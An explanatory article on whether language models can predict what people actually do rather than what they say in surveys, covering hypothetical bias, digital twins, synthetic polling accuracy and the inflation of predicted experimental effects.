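# Can language models predict what people do, as opposed to what they say?

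## What people say, what they do, and how a model is asked to predict either

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage. Since the early 2020s, researchers and companies have used these models to predict how voters would answer a poll, how volunteers would play a laboratory game, what price shoppers would accept, or which of two chatbot replies a user would prefer. They do this partly because it is cheap. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) ran simulated versions of five economics experiments within minutes, for a trivial sum.

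Checking such a prediction requires a record of real people, which can be of two kinds. A stated judgment is an opinion, intention, priority or hypothetical choice that a person reports in words or on a scale. Revealed behavior is what a person is recorded doing when the act has consequences for them, such as buying, clicking, donating or leaving. The stated–revealed gap is the difference between the two for the same people or people like them.

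*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a benchmark of simulated survey answers, warns researchers not to mistake plausible language for valid evidence about respondents. Even a simulated answer that matches the real survey perfectly can mislead anyone who wants to know what the respondents would do, because people don't always do what they say.

### From an opinion to a purchase

Suppose a pollster asks Maria whether clean drinking water matters to her. This is an opinion item, and she can say yes without intending to buy a water filter or even wanting one. If the pollster asks how likely she is to buy a filter in the next three months, her answer is a stated intention. A market researcher might show her a $60 countertop filter and ask whether she would buy it at that price, or what the most is that she would pay. Her answers are hypothetical choices, and economists call the most she would pay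 her willingness to pay.

In an incentivized choice, people answer the same question with real money at stake. One standard method is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak lottery, which Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) describe alongside several kinds of auction in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*. Maria names the most she would pay for the filter, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she must buy the filter at the drawn price; otherwise she cannot buy it. Suppose the filter is worth $50 to her. If she names $60 and the draw is $55, she pays $5 more than the filter is worth to her. If she names $40 and the draw is $45, she misses the chance to buy it for $5 less than it is worth to her. Her figure affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she does best to name what the filter is actually worth to her.

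Logged field behavior is at the far end of the range. The shop's records show whether Maria bought the filter, and no researcher was present.

*Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, describes a similar range with five classes of realism, using drivers' route choices as the example. An online survey about tolls and travel times is the least realistic. Next come a driving simulator with real toll charges, trips that participants make in their own cars on instruction, and routes that drivers report themselves or that a GPS device in the car records. Phone data from the network operator is the most realistic, because it records drivers without influencing them. Haghani and colleagues also counted the studies that compared hypothetical choices with each of these benchmarks. Thirty-nine used experiments with at least some real consequences, the class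 that includes the simulator, and only 7 used naturalistic observation. So most of the figures on willingness to pay treat what people did in an experiment with real money at stake as their real behaviour.

### How far words and deeds diverge

Economists call the gap in willingness to pay hypothetical bias, and they usually express it as the stated payment divided by the real one, so a ratio of 1.5 means that people overstate by half. Estimates from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, vary. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 115 comparisons from 77 studies of consumer goods and services and found that stated payments exceed real ones by 21% on average. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), by Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu, covered 131 studies. According to a news release on their work, Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018),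 stated payments were almost double the real ones on average. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (2020), by Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, reports a mean ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41 across 462 comparisons.

That last pair of numbers explains much of the disagreement, because a minority of very large ratios raises the mean. Schmidt and Bijmolt dropped two outliers, in one of which people stated $109 and paid $12, and averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which reduces the effect of the large ones. The kind of good explains less than one might expect. In the data of Atozou and colleagues, the median is 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones, and the earlier meta-analyses they compare disagree about which kind has the larger bias. A stated price for an ordinary product is probably 20 to 40% too high, but a tenth of the private-goods ratios exceed 3.69, and an average can't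 be used to predict which products those will be.

Some of the variation in overstatement is predictable. When researchers ask people directly what they would pay, Schmidt and Bijmolt estimate an overstatement of 9% for an everyday convenience good and 28% for a specialty good, which takes effort to find and judge. The estimates rise to 19% and 40% for indirect methods, in which people choose repeatedly among product variants and the researcher infers a price from their choices. Marketing textbooks had favored indirect methods because choosing among products feels more like shopping. In 16 of the 115 comparisons, the real payment was higher than the hypothetical one.

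Psychologists usually ask instead whether the people who intend to do something are the ones who do it. They answer with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behavior, from ten meta-analyses that together cover 422 studies. That is large by the standards of psychology, and it means that intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behavior (the square of 0.53). Morwitz, in *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, reviews some 60 years of marketing research and similarly finds that intentions predict sales, but imperfectly.

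People who say they won't act generally don't, so most mismatches between what people say and what they do come from the many who say they will act and then don't. Psychologists call them inclined abstainers. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, a meta-analysis on exercise at the level that public-health guidelines recommend, puts the gap at 48% and attributes it to people who intended to exercise that much but didn't.

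The economists' ratio and the psychologists' correlation measure different errors. If every shopper overstated by a fifth, the ratio would be 1.2 and the correlation would be 1, and a company could correct its forecast by dividing by 1.2. The ratio could be 1 if half the shoppers overstated and half understated, even though their statements would be little help in predicting who would buy. A model that imitates people's statements can reproduce either error.

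### Why people do not do what they say

The simplest cause is that a wrong answer has no consequences for the person who gives it. Haghani and colleagues note that a respondent to a hypothetical question has no strong reason to consider her budget or think hard about her answer. She may also have a reason to mislead. If Maria suspects that the manufacturer is setting a price, she has reason to understate what she would pay, which may partly explain why some comparisons find that people pay more than they said they would. If the question is about a public good that other people's donations will fund, she can exaggerate what she would give without having to pay it, and doing so might get it built.

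Social desirability pushes people toward answers that make them look generous or responsible. Haghani and colleagues expect it to matter most where the choice has a moral side, as with conservation or public health. It should affect Maria's answer less if she would buy the filter for the taste of her tea than if its maker promises to save the oceans.

Survey designers have tried remedies that offer some evidence about these explanations. According to Crane, Penn and Hu found that stressing the importance of honest answers cut the difference between stated and real spending by 95%, asking respondents how certain they were cut it by 99%, and warning them beforehand that people tend to exaggerate cut it by 41%. Penn acknowledged, though, that some earlier studies had cast doubt on such techniques. Atozou and colleagues find a less complete improvement, with a median ratio of 1.08 where researchers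 used a remedy and 1.58 where they did not. If these figures are roughly right, careless and half-sure answers account for much of the hypothetical bias that experiments measure. But those experiments usually compare stated spending with payments made in the same kind of setting. Hu himself is cautious about treating those payments as "real" spending and thinks the true gap could be larger.

Some causes of the gap between what people say and what they do arise after they answer, so no question wording can remove them. Maria may sincerely plan in March to buy a water filter and still not own one in June. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot an intended act after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when something else divided their attention. People also meet temptations they did not foresee. A calm or well-fed person misjudges how she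 will choose when excited or hungry, which psychologists call a hot–cold empathy gap. People with weaker self-control carry out fewer of their intentions. A familiar place or hour can also set off a habit without any decision. If Maria buys bottled water every Friday, she may keep buying it despite her new opinion of filters.

Some practice with a behavior therefore makes intentions steadier and so better predictors, but a great deal of practice turns the behavior into a habit that intentions no longer govern. Stability appears to be the best single sign that an intention will lead to action. Glasman and Albarracín, in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, found the same for attitudes across 128 experimental conditions: attitudes predicted behavior better when people recalled them easily, held them steadily, and had direct experience of the thing in question. That fits the large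 overstatements for specialty goods, which people find hard to judge. What people say about new products is not necessarily useless, though, since Schmidt and Bijmolt found no significant difference between innovations and established products once they controlled for other features.

### Behavior is not automatically the truer preference

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to treat survey answers as evidence of what people value, rather than as noise around what they buy. Some people believe that life is priceless and still fail to fasten a seatbelt. Their behavior shows inattention or weak self-control, and an economist who used it to estimate how much they value survival would get a figure that is far too low.

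Market prices also reflect more than the one thing a researcher wants to measure. Dangerous jobs pay more, and economists have used the extra pay to estimate how much workers demand for accepting a risk of death. But dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many other ways, the people who take them are not typical, and the method assumes that workers can weigh tiny changes in mortality risk, which people do badly. Similarly, Maria's kitchen counter may be empty because she doesn't want a filter, or because she wants one but is short of $60 this month.

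Someone who has to predict behavior should test those predictions against what people do. A shop that orders stock needs to know what customers will buy, even if they would have preferred something else on reflection. What people would endorse is a separate question, which becomes important when developers decide what an AI system should aim at.

### Three ways to get a prediction out of a model

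*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the use of language models to simulate human research subjects, distinguishes asking a model as an expert from asking it as a subject. The expert version is a direct forecast, in which the researcher describes the filter, the shop and the customers, and asks what share will buy. The output is a number, or a set of proportions if the question has several possible answers.

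In the subject version, the model role-plays a person. The prompt describes someone ("a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio with two children") and tells the model to answer as that person would. A simulated respondent like this costs almost nothing, so researchers create hundreds or thousands and average their answers. They often call the collection a silicon sample. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data on one real individual. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes twins whose prompts contain a person's earlier survey responses and interview transcripts.

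Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 a classic survey question about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the original respondents had called the increase unfair. The researchers had the model role-play people with political identities ranging from socialist to libertarian, and also varied the price. The simulated socialists objected more than the libertarians, and larger increases drew more objections, as one would expect. But in about half of the combinations of politics and price, all 100 runs produced the same answer, so simulating 100 moderates may provide no more information than simulating one.

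Anthis and colleagues worry that role-play also makes simulated people unrealistically agreeable, because developers train commercial models to be helpful and pleasant. They expect expert-style prompts to become more common for that reason, though they recommend keeping both approaches.

Forecasts and role-play both use a prompted model, which receives a question but no further training on the data at issue. The remaining method is fine-tuning, in which researchers continue a model's training on human data so that its outputs shift toward what those people said or did. Fine-tuning on survey answers makes a model better at imitating survey answers. A behavior-trained model is instead fine-tuned on records of what people did, such as the shop's sales.

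### Three things to predict, and how they come apart

A model can be asked to predict the distribution of responses in a group (what share of customers buys the filter), one individual's response (whether Maria buys it), or a treatment effect (how many extra sales a $10 discount brings). A treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between people who receive an intervention and a control group.

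Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Suppose 30% of customers buy. A model that predicts "no" for every customer is right about 70% of them, but its predicted share of buyers is zero. A model that predicts "yes" for a random 30% of customers gets the share exactly right, but on average it is right about only 58% of individual customers (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Suppose the discount then raises the share who buy from 30% to 36%. A model that predicts a rise from 50% to 56% gets the treatment effect exactly right but overestimates both sales rates by 20 percentage points.

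The same arithmetic helps explain a result from Abdel Haq and colleagues. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of invented life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that picks it will match a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 58% of the time. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority preference in roughly 86 to 92% of pairs. They say they have not shown that it can recover the preferences of particular individuals.

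Treatments also tend to change behavior less than they change intentions. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. A medium-to-large change in intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in behavior. Even if a model predicted the effect on intentions perfectly, its prediction would therefore be too high as an estimate of the effect on behavior.

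### The test–retest ceiling

People are inconsistent, and a model should not have to predict a person's answers better than the person can. Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking the same question twice, often two weeks apart. They often then divide the model's accuracy by the test–retest ceiling, which is how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the model matches 68%, its normalized accuracy is 85%. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of about 1,000 simulated individuals that reached a normalized accuracy of 85% on a long-running American social survey. That figure is relative to people's own consistency and is not the share of answers the model got right.

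The ceiling is a fair benchmark rather than a mathematical maximum. Suppose each answer is a person's settled view plus some momentary noise. If the settled view accounts for 64% of the variation in answers, two answers from the same person correlate at 0.64. A model that predicted the settled view perfectly would correlate with either answer at 0.8 (the square root of 0.64), because only the person's answer would contain noise.

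A ceiling also applies only to the measure it came from. Maria's consistency on a seven-point scale shows how predictable her answers are, but it is weak evidence of how predictable her purchases are. For many acts, nobody can run the retest. Two weeks after Maria buys the filter, she already owns one, so she no longer faces the same choice.

### What success on surveys implies about behavior

Researchers often show that a model matches people in one setting and then rely on it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and note that it has no statistical guarantee. We can work out how weak the inference is when it goes from statements to behavior.

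Write M for the model's prediction, S for what people state and B for what they do, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose M correlates 0.8 with S, an excellent result, and S correlates 0.3 with B. Then each of M and B splits into a part that follows the statement and a remainder that does not:

M = 0.8 S + e, where e has variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

B = 0.3 S + u, where u has variance 1 − 0.09 = 0.91

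The remainder u is the part of behavior that the statement doesn't predict, because of things like forgetting, habit and lack of money. The correlation between M and B is 0.8 × 0.3, plus the covariance of e and u (how much the two remainders vary together). If the model's output contains no information about behavior beyond what is in the statements, that covariance is zero and the correlation is 0.24. The model would then account for 64% of the variation in what people say and about 6% of the variation in what they do.

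Without that assumption, a model with an excellent survey score might predict behavior well, or its predictions might be negatively correlated with behavior. The covariance of e and u can lie anywhere between plus and minus √(0.36 × 0.91), or about 0.57, so the model's correlation with behavior can lie anywhere from about −0.33 to 0.81.

The 0.3 is an illustration. Sheeran and Webb report a higher average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and behavior, which raises the central figure to 0.42 and shifts the range to about −0.08 to 0.93. A model that predicts statements well is guaranteed to correlate positively with behavior only if the squares of the two known correlations (model with statements, and statements with behavior) add up to more than 1. If statements correlate with behavior at 0.53, the model's correlation with statements must be above about 0.85.

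Where a real model falls in the range depends on what its training text contained. Horton and colleagues are fairly hopeful because people write at length about what they bought, how they bargained and how many hours they worked, and because the training data also include most published social science. Such text would push the covariance above zero. Anthis and colleagues point out that internet text reflects what people say rather than what they do. If a model's simulated people are also more high-minded than real survey respondents, the covariance could turn negative for the acts people describe too flatteringly. Only a comparison with recorded behavior can settle where a model falls, and Horton and colleagues agree that simulated results still need confirmation from real people.

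The calculation is valid only if all three correlations are computed over the same units. The 0.53 is a correlation across people. Many published scores for language models are correlations across experiments, with each experiment's average effect as a single point, and multiplying one kind of correlation by the other gives a meaningless number.

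## Predicting survey answers

Survey answers should be the easiest human responses for a language model to predict. They are already in words, and the model's training text includes decades of published polls and extensive debate about the topics polls cover.

Argyle and colleagues began this line of research with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote descriptions of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and had a language model predict how each of them voted. The predictions matched the respondents' vote choices 90% of the time, according to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a report by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. But party loyalty makes votes easy to guess. Suppose 90% of voters identify with a party and 95% of those vote for its candidate. Guessing that partisans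 vote for their own party, and flipping a coin for everyone else, would be right 90.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5).

Other researchers soon found problems, which Verasight also describes. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) showed that the technique works much better for majority groups, especially white respondents, than for others. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found simulated answers vary far less than real ones, and that the same prompt gave different results over three months.

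### One simulated survey, step by step

Suppose a pollster wants to use a language model to predict whether Americans would accept higher water bills to pay for replacing lead pipes. She first needs profiles of people for the model to simulate. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* used 2,000 real interviews, turning each respondent's race, age, education, party and similar attributes into a written persona. One might read: "You are a 41-year-old Hispanic woman in Arizona with a two-year college degree. You rent your home and usually vote Democratic." The pollster adds her question, with numbered answers, and tells the model to reply as this person would.

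The model gives every possible next word or digit a probability, and software normally draws one of them at random. If "1" (support) has a probability of 70%, Maria's profile will produce support in about seven runs out of ten. If the model gives support the same 70% probability for a hundred different profiles, random draws will yield roughly 70 supporters, but always taking the most likely answer will yield 100. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly, as *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) does for open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect.

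The pollster then weights the answers, as in an ordinary poll. Suppose 60% of the profiles describe college graduates, who make up 40% of the population. Each graduate profile counts as 0.67 of a person (40/60) and every other profile as 1.5 (60/40). If half of the graduates and 70% of the others support the higher bills, weighting raises the estimate from 58% to 62%. A pollster can also draw profiles in the right proportions from the start. For its Senate forecasts, Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a table that estimates how common each of 21 million combinations of traits is.

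Finally, the pollster compares the result with a survey of real people. That survey has sampling error, so even a perfect simulation would not match it exactly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* estimates this error by splitting the real respondents in two and measuring how much a sample from one half differs from the other half.

Interviewing more people reduces the error in a human poll, but adding more simulated respondents helps little because they all share the errors of one model. In another Verasight report, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that going from 500 simulated people to 5,000 barely changed the error.

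### Where the averages go wrong

The same report from Morris and colleagues shows how much accuracy depends on the question. Their system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. On subjects that were recent or less often polled, the error reached 12.8 points. An earlier test, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, found a similar pattern, with an error of about 4 points on Trump approval and much larger errors on less familiar questions. Pollsters publish presidential approval almost daily, so a model may have already learned the figure. The larger errors are a better guide to what a paying client would get, since clients don't need to simulate a survey whose result is already published.

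In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, published a study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Smith and colleagues (2026) gave digital twins profile information about people and compared the twins' answers with high-quality opinion polls. They tested more than one AI model and looked separately at topical questions, factual knowledge and how certain the simulated people seemed. They concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

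A simulation can easily exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the disagreement within them. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. A simulation that returns 95% and 5% widens the gap between the parties from 20 points to 90 and removes most of the disagreement within each party. National support is still 50%, so comparing only that figure would reveal neither error. Party explains 4% of the variation in the real answers and 81% in the simulated ones. For this reason, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* scores simulated publics separately on the party gap, the spread within each party, and the share of variation that party explains.

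### Adding five hundred answers to the profile

A model given only a short demographic profile can do little but generalize about groups. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how much it helps to tell the model far more about each person. They started with Americans who had already spent an average of 145 minutes answering over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They put all of a person's answers into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to create that person's "digital twin". They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The twins answered the same questions.

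The researchers registered the studies' 164 outcomes in advance. These outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms, willingness to share a news article and likelihood of applying for a job, so the test was mainly of stated judgments.

Peng and colleagues scored each twin's accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between its answers and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If Maria answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy for that answer is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between human answers and twin answers.

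| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 500-plus answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. A model given no information about the person achieved 0.105 of that 0.119 gain. Adding the detailed answers to the demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy, but it did help the model rank people, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

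Accuracy and correlation can diverge because a model may rank two people correctly but get their scores wrong. In an example from the paper, two people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model using demographic profiles might predict 3 for both. If it used the full profiles, it might predict 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order.

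The twins' averages were not very accurate either, differing from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's answers are). The researchers estimated that asking ten real people would give about as good an average. Switching to other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help much. The highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from the original GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

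### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins misrepresented the people they were supposed to imitate. The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins stayed too close to the underlying model. Their answers were less spread out than the human ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer differed by 17.5% of the scale from that of a model with no profile, and by 25.2% from that of its human counterpart.

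Stereotyping accounts for much of the movement that did occur. The full twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographic facts, differing by 13.2% of the scale. Although the model had hundreds of answers about Maria's personality and habits, it seems to have relied mostly on facts such as her age, education and party.

The paper also finds representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. There was ideological bias too. Compared with the humans' answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for healthcare and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive.

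The fifth distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins tended to score perfectly on factual questions that people got wrong, and they failed to reproduce some well-known irrationalities of human choice. They showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic experiment was in the training data. A researcher who validates a simulation on famous experiments may therefore be testing what the model has memorized.

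Some of these distortions would make the twins worse at predicting what people do than their survey scores suggest. Correlations were lower on questions where one answer makes the respondent look good, and the twins appeared more likely than people to give that answer. They also reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than the people they were modeled on. People already tend to overstate what they would pay for a good cause, and a twin that gives an even higher figure adds to that error.

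### Good averages and poor individual predictions

A model's predictions can reflect a great deal about survey questions and almost nothing about the person answering them. Suppose Maria and three neighbors rate two statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and a model predicts the same ratings for all four.

| | "Clean water matters to me" | "I would attend a council meeting about pipes" |
|---|---|---|
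| Maria | 7 | 1 |
| Omar | 6 | 3 |
| Ruth | 7 | 2 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 |
| Human average | 6 | 2 |
| Model's prediction for everyone | 6 | 2 |

The model predicts both averages exactly. Its accuracy by Peng and colleagues' formula is 0.875, because it misses by an average of 0.75 points on a scale with a range of 6. Across all eight answers, its predictions correlate with the human ones at 0.89 and account for 80% of the variation. All of that success comes from predicting that people care about clean water and dislike council meetings, since the predictions don't capture that Dev cares less than Maria does.

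This helps explain why published correlations for digital twins differ so much. Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews, reported much higher correlations because they calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure just by predicting which questions most people agree with.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated the two kinds of knowledge in four public datasets covering over 400,000 participants and 6,000 survey items. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from each person's answer. For Maria, that leaves +1 on clean water and −1 on the council meeting. The model explained about 3% of the variation in these differences. About 54% of the variation was stable when people answered the same questions again, so a model that knew everyone's settled views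 could in principle have explained about half of it.

The 3% and 54% come from a small part of the data, covering 133 items and 1,728 of the 400,000 participants. These participants also belong to the panel that Peng and colleagues studied, so the agreement with their 4% suggests the arithmetic is right but hardly confirms the result independently. On held-out studies from SocSci210, another of the datasets and a collection of social science experiments, the model explained even less, 0.73%.

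In a revised version from November 2026, Ahn and colleagues looked more closely at the stable part. Some people give higher answers than others to nearly everything, and a model could learn this tendency from a few examples. But the stable differences specific to a person and a question account for about 8.5 times as much variance as this tendency, and the model recovers roughly a tenth of them. For example, it is hard to predict Maria's view of council meetings from her enthusiasm for clean water, and her other answers may not help either. Most of these differences remained unrecovered with richer profiles and with different models. Two models recovered less of them after being fine-tuned on human answers.

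A model that can't predict individual people's answers can still be useful to a pollster who wants the national average, provided the average is right. But it isn't enough for a company choosing which customers to send a filter catalog, which needs predictions about each customer.

### Repeating the survey

A company with no human data might run its simulation twice and take agreement between the runs as a sign of quality. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research consortium's blog, summarizes a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr that tested whether such agreement indicates quality. They ran the same 123-variable survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three samples of real people and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

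The simplest method, which generates a whole batch of respondents from one prompt, gave unstable results, with an average pass rate of 0.59 on the checks for consistency between waves. Generating respondents one after another raised the rate to 0.75. A two-stage method, which creates a varied set of personas and then expands it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for human samples. The better methods mostly improved consistency, and agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 on average in nearly all of the synthetic conditions.

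Simulated people can answer surveys more consistently than real people do. In the updated version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulations built from interviews gave the same answer to 96% of the items on a social survey when researchers ran them again, while the people interviewed repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks. People change their minds, misread questions and answer carelessly. A model run twice with the same prompt repeats its errors too, so its consistency is not evidence that its answers are right.

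### Votes, where an answer meets an act

All the comparisons so far treat the human survey as the truth. Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, questions that assumption in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026). Pew found that silicon samples and real samples differ, and Recht asks which one is right and whether we should trust the online panel.

Recht's answer distinguishes measurement from forecasting. A measurement needs something that exists and can be quantified, and the share of people who "would vote for" a candidate today is rather vague. A forecast predicts a quantity that will become known later, such as the number of ballots cast for that candidate. A good forecast doesn't require talking to voters. Some experts predict elections from economic growth, incumbency and presidential approval, and Recht doesn't object to using a language model for the same purpose.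 But an accurate forecast wouldn't show that the model had measured anyone's opinion.

Election results therefore offer a test that does not depend on trusting survey answers. The test works only for vote totals, because ballots are secret and nobody can compare a simulated voter's choice with the real voter's. The 90% agreement that Argyle and colleagues reported is between the model's predictions and what respondents told interviewers about their votes. It also concerned past elections, whose results could have been in the model's training data.

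Verasight avoided the second problem by forecasting 14 competitive US Senate races in 2026. It used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each party, and froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day. It then compared them with preliminary returns and with polling averages from the day of the freeze.

| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Typical miss on the margin between the parties (root-mean-square error) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
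| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The company has a commercial interest in this result, but anyone can check the forecasts against the returns. The difference is also modest. One extra winner out of 14 means little, and about two-thirds of the gap in squared error comes from the stronger Republican lean. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecast and 5.1 for the polls. Nobody could have made that correction in advance, because the lean became known only after the votes were counted.

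The polls themselves were off by 6.4 points. Some people changed their minds in those five weeks, some who intended to vote stayed home, and the polls probably reached an unrepresentative group. A simulation that reproduced the polls perfectly would have been off by the same amount. To do better, it would have needed information about voting beyond what people told pollsters.

Much of the information the simulation did have came from earlier votes. Verasight had calibrated its table of personas to the 2024 election results and recent party identification figures, which would help any forecast, with or without a language model. In Recht's terms, the simulation is closer to a forecast from background conditions than to a poll. Its largest errors were among young voters, independents who lean toward neither party and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups for whom party and past votes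 are least useful for prediction.

For these groups, Verasight again had to compare the simulation with a survey, the CNN Voter Poll. The synthetic respondents got the direction of most demographic divides right, with a correlation of 0.79, but understated their size. Pew found that simulated differences were exaggerated. The methods may explain some of the disagreement, because Verasight kept the model's probabilities, which preserve the uncertainty about each voter. Since the error can go either way, a pollster can't correct simulated subgroups by shrinking every difference by the same amount.

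## Predicting the effects of experiments on attitudes and on actions

Suppose the pollster has estimated how many Americans would accept higher water bills to replace lead pipes, and her client now asks what would raise the figure. The client has drafted a leaflet about lead and children's health. The pollster would normally measure its treatment effect with an experiment in which a random half of the respondents read it before answering. But testing forty drafts this way would require a very large sample, so it would help if a language model could predict which ones are worth testing.

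### Subtracting one simulated average from another

The usual method copies the experiment. The researcher gives the model Maria's profile and asks how strongly Maria supports the higher bills, from 0 to 100, then repeats the prompt with the leaflet's text added. After doing this for a thousand profiles, the researcher averages the answers in each condition and takes the difference. If the averages are 58 without the leaflet and 70 with it, the predicted effect is 12 points.

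Suppose that real people average 55 without the leaflet and 61 with it, an effect of 6 points. The simulation was then 3 points too high without the leaflet and 9 points too high with it. If it had instead been 3 points too high without the leaflet and 3 points too low with it, its averages would have been more accurate overall, but both would have been 58, so it would have predicted no effect.

### Seventy survey experiments

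*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer, Nature, 2026) tested this method on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that came out well. GPT-4 simulated the participants.

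The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), used a slightly different set of 476 effects and reported a correlation of 0.85. Memorization alone can't explain the results, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The 0.85 is a correlation across experiments, so it does not measure how well GPT-4 predicts an individual's response.

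The predicted effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley, who wrote a commentary on the Nature paper. The earlier version gives a correction factor of 0.56, which reduces the leaflet's predicted effect from 12 points to 6.7, close to the real 6. Multiplying every prediction by 0.56 leaves the correlation at 0.85, so a high correlation is not evidence that the predicted sizes are right. A researcher who planned a study using the uncorrected prediction would recruit far too few participants, because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many.

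Studies in this literature commonly find that models inflate effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarizes a large replication project by Cui and colleagues, in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects in dozens of psychology experiments. It reproduced only 46 to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another (for example, a leaflet persuades parents more than other people). GPT-4 often produced larger effects than the human participants had, and sometimes produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. A model with that tendency will do badly on a batch of forty leaflets that mostly don't work, even if it does well on a collection of successful experiments.

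Part of the reason may be that many survey respondents skim the leaflet, while a model processes all of it and then immediately answers a question on the same subject. The narrow spread of simulated answers can also inflate effects when researchers measure them in standard deviations. For example, if the leaflet adds 6 points in both cases, the effect is 0.25 standard deviations when people's answers have a standard deviation of 24, but 0.5 when simulated answers have a standard deviation of 12.

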